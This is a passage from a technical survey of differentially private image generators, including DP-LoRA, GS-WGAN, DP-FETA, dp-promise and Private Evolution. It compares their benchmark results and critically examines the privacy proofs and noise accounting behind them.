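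The benchmark also ranks DP-LoRA above DP-LDM. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 10, DP-LoRA reaches 77.2% accuracy and an FID of 27.8, compared with 64.8% and 47.4 for DP-LDM. But its fine-tuning took 20.5 hours, while DP-LDM's took 2.5. Training fewer parameters should not take eight times as long, but averaging over many noise draws would, so the averaging probably explains DP-LoRA's better scores too. A fair test would train the full attention modules with the same averaging.

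Rank has little effect in DP-LoRA. Raising it from 16 to 64 quadruples the number of trained parameters and doubles the norm of the noise, but the FID on 64×64 faces rose only from 8.4 to 9.0. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' argument that noise in most directions does little harm in fine-tuning.

### Choosing parameters by their gradients

If most of the noise is harmless, where it goes may matter more than how long the vector is. In an extreme case, *DP-SAPF* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, which has about a billion parameters, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10.

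| Method | Accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| DP-LoRA on all attention layers | 13.3% | 384.3 |
| DP-LoRA without the middle block | 69.7% | 31.3 |
| DP-SAPF | 74.6% | 24.6 |
| LoRA without privacy | 82.4% | 12.9 |

DP-LoRA failed when applied to every attention layer, with accuracy close to the 10% expected from guessing. Leaving out the network's middle block fixed this. That block contains only one of the many attention layers, so leaving it out barely shortens the noise vector, and the failure must have come from the noise in that block. Gong and colleagues found that gradients there were especially small compared with the noise. The block also processes the most compressed form of the image, so errors in it can affect the whole picture.

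Finding the fragile block by trial and error would use private data, so DP-SAPF does the search privately. It passes the private images through the public model, computes the gradient for each query, key and value matrix, limits each image's influence and adds noise. It then ranks the matrices by noisy gradient size and applies LoRA and DP-SGD only to the highest-ranked ones. Matrices with large gradients have more to gain from training, and the noise is less likely to obscure their gradients. Results varied little when the method kept between 20% and 50% of the matrices, and the chosen ones tended to be near the network's input and output.

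DP-SAPF lowered FID by 83.1% compared with DP-LoRA, averaged over four datasets. This figure overstates the benefit of selecting parameters carefully if DP-LoRA collapsed on other datasets as it did on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the middle block achieved most of the improvement, and the ranking lowered FID by a further 6.7 points. DP-LoRA did not collapse on the smaller networks of Tsai and colleagues or of DPImageBench, so the collapse may be specific to Stable Diffusion or to the training settings.

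Private fine-tuning may also work less well for other kinds of generator. *Implementing Adaptations for Vision AutoRegressive Model* (2025) studies a model that builds an image from coarse to fine, predicting each finer version from the coarser ones. Without privacy, the model adapted to new datasets better than diffusion models did, but its performance suffered under differential privacy. A strong public model is therefore not enough by itself, and methods developed for diffusion models may not work for other generators.

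### The dispute over public data

This approach depends on the pretraining data being public. In *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (2022), Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini object that data scraped from the web is often public only in the sense that anyone can download it. People may have posted a photograph for friends, or someone else may have posted it without their permission. A model can memorise such images in pretraining, and the later private fine-tuning does not protect them. Calling the result "differentially private" could mislead the people in those pictures.

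Researchers disagree about which public data is acceptable for pretraining. Gong and colleagues excluded LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, from DPImageBench because of privacy and copyright concerns. Liu and colleagues used a model pretrained on LAION to generate faces from text descriptions. They accept that public data may contain sensitive information, but argue that using it remains the most promising way to get useful results from large models, and they hope for better-curated datasets.

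Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini also argue that the usual tests exaggerate what pretraining can do, because the "private" data looks too much like the public data. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both consist of web photographs of similar objects. The handwritten letters that Liu and colleagues used as public data for MNIST match even more closely, since both datasets come from the same US government handwriting collection. A third objection is that the largest models often run only on another company's servers, so using one can mean sending that company the private data.

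Ghalebikesabi and colleagues offer Camelyon as evidence that pretraining helps even when the public and private datasets differ a lot. Their classifier, trained on synthetic tissue images, reached 91.1% accuracy on real ones, slightly above the 90.5% of a classifier trained privately on real images. But they had also pretrained the first classifier on ImageNet, which may account for some of its accuracy. The benchmark's results are better evidence because pretraining the generator was the only change. It raised accuracy by 5.3 points on Camelyon but by only one point on EuroSAT.

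Gong and colleagues acknowledge in the DP-SAPF paper that Stable Diffusion's training data may overlap with their test datasets. They therefore test several public models and compare only methods that use the same one. This makes the ranking of methods fairer, but if the public model was trained on the test images, every method will still score better than it should.

Pretraining on a small, unrelated public dataset may be worse than using no public data. When Tsai and colleagues pretrained on CIFAR-10 instead of ImageNet, DP-LoRA's FID on 32×32 faces at ε = 10 rose from 7.7 to 39.3. DPDM reached about 21 on such faces without any public data, though the two papers' scores are only roughly comparable. DPDM trains its whole network on the faces, while DP-LoRA has to rely on features learned from CIFAR-10's 50,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles.

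## Changing which gradient receives the noise

Freezing part of a network shortens the noise vector, but it also limits what the network can learn. Several methods published between 2019 and 2021 instead train the whole generator and add noise to the gradient with respect to the generated image, which has fewer entries than the gradient with respect to a network's parameters.

### Splitting the generator's gradient

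A DPGAN makes its discriminator private, so its generator is also private by post-processing. This protects more than necessary, because nobody releases the discriminator. Chen, Orekondy and Fritz (2020), in *GS-WGAN*, therefore trained the discriminator without noise and protected only the information it passes to the generator.

For an image x = Gen(v) made from a random vector v, the chain rule splits the gradient of the generator's loss L with respect to its parameters θ into two factors:

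∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂x · ∂x/∂θ.

The first factor describes how each pixel should change to raise the discriminator's score. It depends on private data because the discriminator learned from real images. The second factor describes how the pixels change when the generator's parameters change. It depends only on v and the generator, which is already differentially private. GS-WGAN therefore clips and adds noise to only the first factor, and multiplying the result by the second is post-processing.

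One training step runs as follows.

1. Pick one of 1,000 discriminators at random.
2. Update it without noise, using its own share of the real images and some newly generated ones.
3. Use it to compute ∂L/∂x for each image in a generated batch.
4. Clip each of these gradients to length C = 1 and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every pixel value.
5. Multiply each noisy gradient by ∂x/∂θ, average the results and update the generator.

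On MNIST, Chen and colleagues ran 20,000 such steps with σ = 1.07. They had first trained each discriminator for 2,000 steps with its own temporary generator. This pretraining used no privacy budget because they discarded the temporary generators, and the discriminators can affect the released generator only through noisy gradients.

The W in GS-WGAN stands for Wasserstein, a distance that measures how far the generated images would have to move, on average, to become the real ones. Estimating it requires a discriminator whose score never changes by more than the distance between two images. In theory, the best such discriminator has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere among the real and generated images. Training encourages this by adding the penalty

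(‖∇Dis(x̂)‖ − 1)²

at random points x̂ between real and generated images.

With a standard GAN loss, Chen and colleagues measured gradient lengths of about 12 ± 10, so a clipping norm near 1 would remove most of the signal. With the Wasserstein loss, the lengths stayed close to 1, which makes C = 1 a natural clipping norm, and clipping changed the gradients much less. The penalty used with the Wasserstein loss only encourages short gradients, so the privacy guarantee still depends on clipping.

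Each discriminator trains on a separate share of the data to save privacy budget. If a single discriminator learned from the whole dataset, every generator step would depend on every private image, and random sampling would give no extra protection. With 1,000 shares, each MNIST image affects only one discriminator, which has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being picked at each step. But each discriminator then has only 60 real images to learn from. Chen and colleagues tried between 250 and 1,500 shares and found that using more than 1,000 did not necessarily help.

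The shares can also stay with their owners, such as separate hospitals, because only noisy image gradients have to leave each site. In a test on handwritten characters from many users, each update required sending about 0.15 megabytes, compared with 39 megabytes for a method that sends gradients for the discriminator's parameters. But the privacy budget in that test was ε = 599, which gives practically no formal protection.

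### Noise that grows with the image

A grey MNIST image has 784 pixel values, while the discriminator of Bie and colleagues has 1.72 million parameters, so at the same σ and C, a noise vector for the image is about 47 times shorter than one for the discriminator's parameters. But its length depends on the image resolution. The table gives the length of the noise relative to a clipped gradient of length C, for σ = 1.07.

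| Image | Noisy values per image | Noise ÷ clipped gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 28×28, grey | 784 | 30 |
| 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 59 |
| 64×64, colour | 12,288 | 119 |
| 128×128, colour | 49,152 | 237 |

With DP-SGD, the noise vector stays the same length at every resolution unless the network grows. The generator probably filters out part of the pixel noise, since that noise mostly points in directions in which no parameter change would move the image. The ratios therefore overstate the harm, but larger images still receive more noise.

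Even for MNIST, the ratio of 30 is much higher than the 5.1 in the DPGAN of Bie and colleagues, although GS-WGAN's noise vector is far shorter. DP-SGD adds one noise vector per batch of real images, while GS-WGAN adds one to each generated image's gradient. In the worst case, a single training image could reverse that gradient, changing it by 2C.

Generating more images per step does not solve this. Averaging over M generated images lowers the noise by a factor of √M, but the only per-step privacy bound Chen and colleagues prove grows in proportion to M. Keeping that bound fixed requires raising σ by the same factor of √M, which cancels the gain. Larger batches therefore help much less here than in DP-SGD, where they are one of the most effective remedies.

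### Matching images without a discriminator

Cao, Bie and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Generate Me*, removed the discriminator. Their method, DP-Sinkhorn, compares a batch of generated images directly with a batch of real ones by finding the matching with the smallest total difference. The difference between two matched images is their difference in pixels, plus a penalty if their labels differ. The matching is soft, so each image can be partly matched with several others, and a fast procedure called Sinkhorn iteration computes it.

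If W is the cost of matching two sets of images, the generator minimises

2W(generated, real) − W(generated, other generated).

The first term pulls the generated images towards the real ones, and the second pushes them apart so they do not all drift towards an average image. As in GS-WGAN, the method adds noise to the gradient for each generated image, and the rest of the calculation is post-processing.

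Cao and colleagues directly tested the effect of moving the noise from the parameter gradients to the image gradients. They trained a simple version of DP-Sinkhorn on MNIST at ε = 10 both ways, tuning the clipping norm separately for the parameter version. Moving the noise lowered the FID from 218.6 to 124.3 but left downstream accuracy almost unchanged, at 80.7% and 80.8%. Improvements to the loss then lowered the FID to 48.4. The test probably understates how well noise on the parameter gradients can work, because it used batches of only 50 real images, far smaller than those that suit DP-SGD.

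The main limit on DP-Sinkhorn's MNIST images is probably its loss, which compares images pixel by pixel, so a digit shifted slightly to one side counts as very different. Noise is not the main limit, since two versions trained without privacy had FIDs of 54.2 and 43.4, and the private model's FID of 48.4 falls between them. Noise mattered more on faces at 32×32 pixels, where the FID was 129.5 without privacy and 189.5 at ε = 10, and accuracy fell from 82.2% to 76.3%. Cao and colleagues could not get meaningful results from GS-WGAN on these faces.

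DP-Sinkhorn was also easier to train, so it should need less tuning on private data. It converged with two optimisers as long as the learning rate was low enough, whereas GS-WGAN failed when the rate was too high or too low.

However, the stated privacy budget may be too low. Each step releases 50 noisy gradients, all computed from the same random batch of real images. With the published MNIST settings (σ = 1.5 and 160,000 steps), the standard formula gives ε = 10 if each gradient counts as a separate release with its own random batch. But an image in the shared batch can affect all 50 gradients, and counting them as a single release gives an ε in the hundreds, by a rough calculation. One real image probably can't reverse all 50 gradients together, so the actual leakage may be much smaller, but this would need a proof. GS-WGAN also computes a whole batch of gradients from one discriminator,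 so its accounting needs the same check.

### Votes from many discriminators

Private aggregation of teacher ensembles (PATE), first developed for classifiers, splits the private data into separate parts, trains a "teacher" network on each without noise, and releases only noisy totals of the teachers' votes. Each image affects only one teacher, so adding teachers strengthens the combined signal without increasing any one image's influence on the total.

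*G-PATE* (2019) applies this idea to GANs. Its teacher discriminators vote on how each generated image should change. Voting privately on all 784 pixel values would use too much of the privacy budget, so the method projects each gradient onto a few random directions and sorts the resulting values into bins. Chen and colleagues ran it with 2,000 teachers and 10 directions. On average, ten random directions keep about 1.3% of the squared length of a gradient with 784 entries, so each vote contains little information about the picture.

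Wang, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *DataLens*, compressed the gradients differently.

1. Each teacher keeps the k largest entries of its gradient, ignoring their signs, and sets the others to zero.
2. It randomly rounds each remaining entry to +1 or −1, with probabilities that preserve the entry's average value after rescaling.
3. The method adds up all the teachers' votes and adds Gaussian noise to every total.
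4. It keeps only the sign of each total that passes a threshold and sets the rest to zero.

If one teacher reverses all k of its votes, the vector of totals changes by 2√k. For MNIST at ε = 10, Wang and colleagues used k = 350, which gives a sensitivity of 37. Voting on all 784 pixels would give 56, so the compression allows about a third less noise. But it also discards small entries, which may carry fine detail.

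The threshold in the last step is post-processing, so it removes noise without using any privacy budget. Much of the noise still gets through, however. Wang and colleagues usually set the threshold between half and one standard deviation of the noise, and noise alone passes it between 32% and 62% of the time. Many pixels can therefore receive a random push even when no teacher votes for them.

The table shows the results at ε = 10, as Cao and colleagues report them. The accuracy figures are for a convolutional classifier.

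| Method | FID, MNIST | Accuracy, MNIST | FID, Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-PATE | 177.2 | 51% or 80.9% | 205.8 | 50% or 69.3% |
| DataLens | 173.5 | 80.7% | 167.7 | 70.6% |
| GS-WGAN | 61.3 | 80% | 131.3 | 65% |
| DP-Sinkhorn | 48.4 | 83.2% | 128.3 | 71.1% |

G-PATE has two accuracy figures because Chen and colleagues ran its published code and got much lower scores than those in the original paper. The images in the two papers look about equally good, according to Cao and colleagues, so the difference may come from how the two teams trained their classifiers.

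DataLens has a much worse FID than GS-WGAN on MNIST but about the same accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that keeping only the largest gradient entries preserves what a classifier needs but loses some of the detail that makes an image look real. Their compression helps most under strict privacy. At ε = 1, DataLens reached 71.2% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 58.1% for G-PATE and 14.3% for GS-WGAN, which is little better than guessing. The same compression only marginally improved classifiers trained with DP-SGD.

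### Why a shorter noise vector was not enough

The retuned DPGAN of Bie and colleagues beat all four methods on MNIST with an FID of 12.8, even though it adds noise to the gradients of all its discriminator's parameters. If the privacy budget of DP-Sinkhorn or GS-WGAN is larger than stated, DPGAN's lead over that method at equal privacy is even wider.

GS-WGAN's FID of 61.3 looked like a large improvement because Chen and colleagues compared it with a weak baseline, a DPGAN with an FID of 179.2. Part of the improvement probably came from training the discriminator without noise, rather than from adding noise to a smaller gradient. Bie and colleagues got a similar benefit from extra discriminator steps. Their discriminator could also learn from all 60,000 images, whereas each GS-WGAN discriminator was trained on only 60.

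Bie and colleagues varied the size of their discriminator and found that the number of noisy values also matters less than the √d formula implies. Shortening the noise vector may therefore have removed mostly harmless noise, while splitting the data, discarding gradient entries or using a pixel-based loss reduced the useful signal.

Results from non-private training also suggest that noise was not the main obstacle. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a classifier trained on images from a non-private GAN reached 84% accuracy on MNIST, only about four points higher than one trained on GS-WGAN images. The non-private version of the GAN that Bie and colleagues used reached 97.0%, so their method had much more room to improve.

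### Adversarial distillation in diffusion models

A diffusion model's gradient can be split in the same way, at the network's output image. *Learning Differentially Private Diffusion Models via Stochastic Adversarial Distillation* (Liu, Wang and Ge, 2024) does this with a method called DP-SAD. A "teacher" diffusion model is first trained on the private images without privacy protection. A second model, the student, is the only one released. It learns to reproduce the teacher's output at each diffusion timestep and to match the private images. It also learns from a discriminator that tries to tell the two models' outputs apart. DP-SAD clips the gradient with respect to the student's output image, adds noise and passes the result back through the student.

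On 64×64 faces at ε = 10, DP-SAD has a reported FID of 11.3 without public pretraining, much better than DPDM's 78.3 at that size. In a separate experiment, removing the discriminator's contribution raised the FID only from 11.7 to 14.6, so most of the advantage over DPDM comes from something else. Liu, Wang and Ge say the diffusion timesteps dilute the privacy noise, and their images improved as they increased the number of timesteps. They used 500 in most experiments.

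The argument for this dilution assumes too little noise. It sums clipped gradients over all 500 timesteps, adds noise with standard deviation σC and divides everything by 500. But one image contributes to all 500 terms, so it can change the sum by hundreds of times C, and the noise would have to be correspondingly larger. To save time, the method then replaces the average over timesteps with the gradient from one random timestep, but still divides the noise by 500. DPDM's noise multiplicity avoids this problem by averaging before clipping.

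DP-SAD's use of the chain rule is also doubtful. In GS-WGAN, the factor without noise depends only on the generator and a random vector. In DP-SAD, the corresponding factor depends on private data, because the student's input during training is a private image with diffusion noise added. Multiplying by that factor is therefore not post-processing. These are objections to the published proof, not measurements of leakage. But until a valid proof establishes DP-SAD's privacy budget, its FID of 11.3 can't be compared with other results at ε = 10.

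### Limiting extreme gradients

An alternative to splitting the gradient is to reduce the effect of clipping on it, for example by changing the clipping norm, C, during training. Cao and colleagues describe a 2019 private GAN that gradually lowers C because gradients tend to shrink during training. This also lowers the noise, but it increases clipping bias if C falls faster than the gradients do. A schedule fixed in advance uses no privacy budget, but choosing C from the private gradients does, and requires noise to protect the choice.

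Another option is to design networks in which very long gradients are rare, much as GS-WGAN's penalty keeps gradient lengths near 1. *DP-aware AdaLN-Zero* (Huang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) applied this to diffusion transformers. These networks often receive extra information, such as a class label or past measurements, which sets scaling factors, shifts and gates for the values inside each block. Unusual inputs can make these settings very large and produce an extremely long gradient. Clipping then shortens the whole gradient, including the parts that were not extreme.

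The method limits the length of the vector that encodes the extra information. It also passes each scaling factor, shift and gate through the function M · tanh(x/M), which barely changes small values and keeps large ones below M in size. DP-SGD stays the same, so the limits need no new privacy analysis as long as they are not derived from private data.

Huang and colleagues tested the method only on time series: hourly electricity use from one meter and two public datasets from electricity transformers. On the meter data with σ = 0.1, the limits cut the forecasting error from 1.64 to 0.67, compared with 0.21 for a model trained without privacy. Moderate limits did no harm in non-private training, but very tight ones removed almost all the benefit in private training.

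The experiments use σ between 0.03 and 0.2, without a reported ε. At such low noise, one training example in a batch could shift the gradient sum by 5 to 33 standard deviations of the noise, so the formal protection would be very weak. It is unclear whether the method would help as much with enough noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee.

The measurements also only partly support the explanation that the limits work by reducing clipping. At σ = 0.1, the limits shortened the longest 1% of gradients by about 10%, but the average factor by which clipping scaled the gradients rose only from 0.71 to 0.72. That change seems too small to explain why the error fell by more than half. The limits may also help by preventing noisy parameters from producing extreme values inside the network, though the experiments do not test this separately.

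For image generators, the benefit probably depends on the network's extra inputs. MNIST models get one of ten labels, each shared by thousands of images, so extreme inputs should be rare. Text descriptions and detailed medical records vary much more and could cause the same problem as unusual electricity readings. In those cases, the limits might also weaken the model's response to rare descriptions, so a test on images should measure quality for rare groups as well as overall FID.

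## Replacing some or all of the noisy gradient steps

The methods described so far learn from the private images mainly through gradients and add noise at every training step. A few methods instead compute something simpler from the private data, such as an average picture or a count of votes. These results contain far fewer numbers than the gradient of a large network, and a method may need only one or a few dozen of them, so they use little privacy budget. They also carry much less information. Some methods use them only to prepare a network for DP-SGD, while others don't use DP-SGD.

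### Warming up on average images

Kecen Li, Chen Gong and colleagues designed DP-FETA (*From Easy to Hard*, 2025) for cases where no suitable public data exists. It keeps DP-SGD but gives it a better starting point. A diffusion model trained from scratch uses some of its few private steps to learn that a face is roughly oval and what colour skin is, information that an average face already contains.

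1. Draw a random batch of private images from one class.
2. Shrink any image whose pixel values form a vector longer than a bound C.
3. Average the batch and add Gaussian noise to every pixel.
4. Repeat until there are 50 average images for a small dataset, or 500 for a large one.
5. Train the diffusion model on the average images, altering them at random so that it does not overfit to so few pictures.
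6. Train it on the private images with DP-SGD.

Only the noisy averages and the DP-SGD steps use privacy budget, because training on the averages is post-processing, which uses none. One image can change an average of B images by at most C/B, so the noise on each pixel has standard deviation σC/B. For example, averaging 6,000 digits with C = 28 and σ = 5 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.02 to pixels that range from −1 to 1.

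Each average image still uses a little of the privacy budget, so DP-SGD has less left and needs a higher noise multiplier. The table shows this trade-off on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 1.

| Average images | σ in DP-SGD | Downstream accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.8 | 77.7% |
| 50 | 13.2 | 82.1% |
| 500 | 16.1 | 80.7% |
| 750 | 19.1 | 79.5% |
| 1,000 | 24.4 | 78.5% |
| 1,250 | 40.0 | 77.4% |

A warm-up with 50 images raises the noise by only 3% and improves accuracy by 4.4 points. With 1,250 images, DP-SGD has to add three times as much noise as it would without a warm-up, yet accuracy is almost the same, so the better starting point makes up for the extra noise on this dataset.

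In the same paper, the warm-up lowered DPDM's FID at ε = 1 from 23.4 to 8.5 on MNIST and from 77.1 to 41.5 on CelebA, but only from 57.1 to 52.8 on Camelyon. With the warm-up, the model needed on average only 18% of the DP-SGD steps to match the final FID of a run without it.

DP-FETA does better than DPDM on CelebA, and probably on CIFAR-10 too. In DPImageBench, Gong and colleagues list an FID of 24.8 for DP-FETA on CelebA at ε = 10, compared with 28.8 for DPDM. On CIFAR-10 they list 114.0 for DP-FETA, slightly worse than DPDM's 110.1, but the DP-FETA figure is doubtful because all six image-quality scores in that row are identical to those for CIFAR-100, which suggests a copying error. The later FETA-Pro paper gives 95.3. DP-FETA also has higher downstream accuracy on CIFAR-10, 43.3% compared with 36.8%.

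The warm-up does little to make the generated images more varied. On CelebA, recall rose only from 0.15 to 0.17, and on EuroSAT it fell from 0.10 to 0.03 although FID improved. An average keeps what most images in a class share and blurs the rest, so an average of dogs in many poses is mostly a brown smear. Kecen Li and colleagues acknowledge that averages of very different images may contain hardly any useful features.

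### Adding a second summary

FETA-Pro, by Gong and colleagues, adds a stage between the average images and DP-SGD. It describes each image x, written as a vector of pixel values, by K = 10,000 numbers. They come in pairs,

√(2/K) · cos(ω·x) and √(2/K) · sin(ω·x),

where each pair has its own random vector ω. The squares of a sine and cosine of the same angle add up to 1, so every image's list of features has length 1, and one image can change the average over N images by at most 1/N. FETA-Pro adds noise to this average once. It then trains a small one-pass generator, like the one in a GAN, until its images have nearly the same average features. Finally, it warms up the diffusion model on 60,000 images from that generator.

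Gong and colleagues call these numbers frequency features and say they capture texture and global structure. The name is a little misleading, because each ω mixes all the pixels at random, whereas an ordinary Fourier transform separates coarse patterns from fine ones. The averaged features describe how the images are distributed as points in pixel space. The older method DP-MERF uses the same features to train its generator, so FETA-Pro in effect runs DP-MERF as part of its warm-up.

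The table compares FIDs under the benchmark's conditions.

| Dataset | DPDM, ε = 10 | DP-FETA, ε = 10 | FETA-Pro, ε = 10 | DPDM, ε = 1 | DP-FETA, ε = 1 | FETA-Pro, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.4 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 36.1 | 13.7 | 8.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 17.1 | 13.3 | 11.6 | 28.8 | 31.4 | 27.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 110.1 | 95.3 | 69.0 | 206.4 | 139.8 | 120.4 |
| CelebA | 28.8 | 24.8 | 20.0 | 153.9 | 60.2 | 48.0 |
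| Camelyon | 29.2 | 27.8 | 20.3 | 111.9 | 52.8 | 31.0 |

The warm-up helps most at ε = 1, where DP-SGD alone learns least. Fashion-MNIST looks like an exception, although the DPDM FID of 53.5 given in the paper's text would fit the pattern. CIFAR-10 remains difficult even at ε = 10, where FETA-Pro's FID of 69.0 is far worse than the 18.4 that PDP-Diffusion reaches after public pretraining.

FETA-Pro's best division of the privacy budget for MNIST at ε = 1 gave 0.3% to the average images, 2.9% to the features and 96.8% to DP-SGD. When the average images took 81%, accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.5%, still above DPDM's 89.2%. Gong and colleagues chose the division separately for each dataset and did not count the search against the privacy budget, while the competing methods ran with default settings. Some of FETA-Pro's lead may therefore come from tuning. DPImageBench has the same lead authors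 as DP-FETA and FETA-Pro, so an independent comparison would be useful.

Warm-up and public pretraining do not combine well. On CelebA at ε = 1, adding FETA-Pro's warm-up worsened PrivImage's FID from 12.3 to 23.1 and PDP-Diffusion's from 17.2 to 25.2. Training on crude pictures probably overwrites some of the detail the network learned from public photographs. Warm-up may also not help generators other than diffusion models. In the benchmark, DP-FETA's warm-up raised DPDM's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 85.6% to 87.3% but lowered DPGAN's from 70.3% to 55.4%.

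### Counting diffusion noise as privacy noise

A diffusion model already adds Gaussian noise to every training image. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2024) argue in *dp-promise* that this noise can provide some of the privacy, so some of the DP-SGD noise is unnecessary.

Their argument treats the noisy image x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · e as the output of a Gaussian mechanism. An image with p pixel values between −1 and 1 has length at most √p, so replacing it with another moves it by at most 2√p. The diffusion process shrinks this distance by the factor √ᾱ_t and adds noise with standard deviation √(1 − ᾱ_t). The largest possible shift, measured in standard deviations of the noise, is therefore

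μ = 2√(p · ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t)).

A smaller μ means more privacy. For MNIST and the usual linear schedule of 1,000 timesteps, μ is about 0.36 at the last timestep and 2.2 at timestep 800. An attacker guessing which of two equally likely images produced x_t would be right at most 57% of the time at the last timestep and 86% at timestep 800. The diffusion noise can therefore give substantial protection only near the end of the schedule, and every further use of an image adds to the privacy loss.

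Wang and colleagues divide training at a timestep S. They train at S and above without clipping gradients or adding noise to them, treating the network's updates as post-processing of the noisy image x_t. They use DP-SGD below S, where the images are too clear for this. They report images roughly 5% to 99% better than those from earlier methods at the same privacy budget.

In an appendix to DPImageBench, Gong and colleagues argue that dp-promise does not strictly satisfy differential privacy, and they leave it out of the benchmark for that reason. Their objection concerns the diffusion noise e, which has to stay secret if it is to protect the image. The training loss compares the network's prediction with e itself, so each update depends on both x_t and e. Anyone who knows both can recover the original image exactly:

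x₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · e) / √ᾱ_t.

A very simple network shows how an update can reveal both. Suppose the network predicts the noise as Ax_t + b, where A is a matrix and b a vector, and takes one step on a single image. The gradient for b is proportional to the prediction error r = Ax_t + b − e, and the gradient for A is proportional to r multiplied by each entry of x_t. Even with more diffusion noise, an observer who sees the parameters before and after the step can work out r from the change in b, then x_t from the change in A, and then e and the original image.

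This example shows that the post-processing argument fails, because post-processing covers only calculations that use x_t and nothing else from the private data. It does not show that a finished dp-promise model leaks its training data, since real updates average many images and come from far more complex networks. Training on x_t alone would be private, but the network would then lack the target it normally learns from. Without a proof that also accounts for e, dp-promise's stated ε is not an established guarantee. Some of its improvement may remain after a correction, since Wang and colleagues also freeze parts of the network before private fine-tuning.

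DPGEN's privacy guarantee, which Dockhorn and colleagues refuted, failed for a similar reason: its training targets were unaltered private images. Removing noise from training usually improves image quality, so a gain in FID can come from a broken guarantee as well as from a real advance. Judging the image quality of a method said to need less noise therefore includes checking its privacy proof. It helps to list every quantity that enters an update and check whether the noise protects all of them.

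### Adding noise to a summary or loss

Instead of using DP-SGD, DP-MERF averages the random features described above over the private images, adds noise to the average, and trains a generator to match the noisy average. Everything after the noise is added is post-processing, so the generator can train for as long as necessary. In the benchmark, DP-MERF took about a minute on CIFAR-10, compared with 20.5 hours for DPDM.

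DP-Kernel adds noise to the training loss instead of the gradients. Its loss, the maximum mean discrepancy, uses a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two images are. The squared discrepancy is the average similarity between pairs of real images, plus that between pairs of generated images, minus twice that between real and generated images. It is zero when the real and generated sets have the same average similarity, as measured by k, to every possible image. The noise is a random function of the generated images, because adding a single random number to the loss would not change the generator's gradient.

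These two methods do best under very strict privacy. The table shows downstream accuracy on Fashion-MNIST in the benchmark.

| Method | ε = 0.2 | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-Kernel | 71.2% | 68.4% | 70.0% |
| DP-MERF | 70.6% | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| DPDM | below 70.6% | 76.4% | 85.6% |

At ε = 0.2, DP-Kernel and DP-MERF had the highest accuracy of all the methods tested. A rough calculation for DP-MERF shows why. With 55,000 images and the benchmark's δ, the Gaussian mechanism needs σ ≈ 26. If labels are ignored, the noise vector has length 26 × √10,000 / 55,000 ≈ 0.05, while the average feature vector can have length up to 1. In a single DPDM step at the same ε, the noise is about 27 times as long as the largest possible signal.

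The same calculation suggests why DP-MERF stops improving. The noise is already small at ε = 0.2, so reducing it further changes little. The remaining error comes from the summary, since many collections of images have nearly the same average features. A generator can match those averages without producing sharp or varied pictures. Gong and colleagues warn that matching averages over the whole dataset can lead to mode collapse. At ε = 10, both DP-MERF and DP-Kernel had a recall of only 0.01 on Fashion-MNIST. DP-SGD can keep learning finer detail as the noise falls, because each step computes new gradients from individual images.

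The exact crossover is uncertain. DP-MERF's accuracy falls by eight points when the privacy budget grows, which should not happen, so differences of a few points may be chance. The benchmark may also understate DPDM's performance under strict privacy. Dockhorn and colleagues reported 71.8% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.2 with a configuration suited to that budget, although their evaluation differed in other ways.

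DP-Kernel also did much better with its original code than in the benchmark, which uses a different generator network. In the DP-FETA paper, Kecen Li and colleagues measured classifier accuracy on Fashion-MNIST of 78.8% for DP-Kernel at ε = 1 and 82.0% at ε = 10, compared with 73.6% and 84.9% for DPDM. They used the test set to choose classifiers, which inflates accuracy somewhat. As in the benchmark, DP-Kernel is ahead under stricter privacy and DPDM gains more from a larger budget, but here DPDM overtakes DP-Kernel at some point above ε = 1.

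Methods that replace gradients with a summary can still be sensitive to noise. DP-NTK uses another set of image features, computed from the gradients of a small network. On MNIST, its accuracy in the benchmark fell from 91.3% at ε = 10 to 50.0% at ε = 1, while DP-MERF's fell only from 81.3% to 80.3%.

### Voting on images from a pretrained model

Private Evolution, which trains nothing on the private images, works as follows.

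1. Ask the pretrained model for a set of images.
2. Let each private image vote for the generated image most similar to it.
3. Add Gaussian noise to the vote counts.
4. Keep the images with the most votes and ask the model for variations of them.
5. Repeat the voting with the new images.

Each private image casts one vote per round, so its influence does not depend on the image's resolution or the generator's parameter count. With the benchmark's eight rounds and 55,000 private images at ε = 1, the noise on each count would have a standard deviation of roughly 12 votes. A generated image with five votes would then be hard to tell from one with none, though one with several hundred would still be easy to identify. Rare kinds of image may therefore disappear here too, even though the method clips no gradients.

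The benchmark's pretrained generator learned from ImageNet. The table shows how well the method worked at ε = 10, with DPDM's accuracy for comparison.

| Dataset | FID | Precision | Accuracy | DPDM's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.2 | 0.59 | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.6 | 0.58 | 24.9% | 6.4% |
| CelebA | 22.0 | 0.28 | 74.2% | 91.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 23.1 | 0.15 | 57.8% | 85.6% |
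| MNIST | 45.3 | 0.08 | 32.7% | 97.7% |
| EuroSAT | 48.1 | 0.08 | 36.8% | 72.8% |
| Camelyon | 69.1 | 0.01 | 64.9% | 79.5% |

Private Evolution has the best FID of any method on CIFAR-10, whose photographs resemble those in ImageNet. On the five datasets that resemble ImageNet less, its images are less useful for training a classifier than those of DPDM, which uses no public data. On Camelyon, only 1% of Private Evolution's images are close to a real tissue scan. Voting selects the generated images that look most like tissue but doesn't train the generator on tissue scans.

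A larger privacy budget does not fix this. At ε = 1, Gong and colleagues report FIDs of 48.0 on MNIST, 23.0 on CelebA and 71.5 on Camelyon. These are only slightly worse than at ε = 10, so noise in the votes is not the main limit on these datasets.

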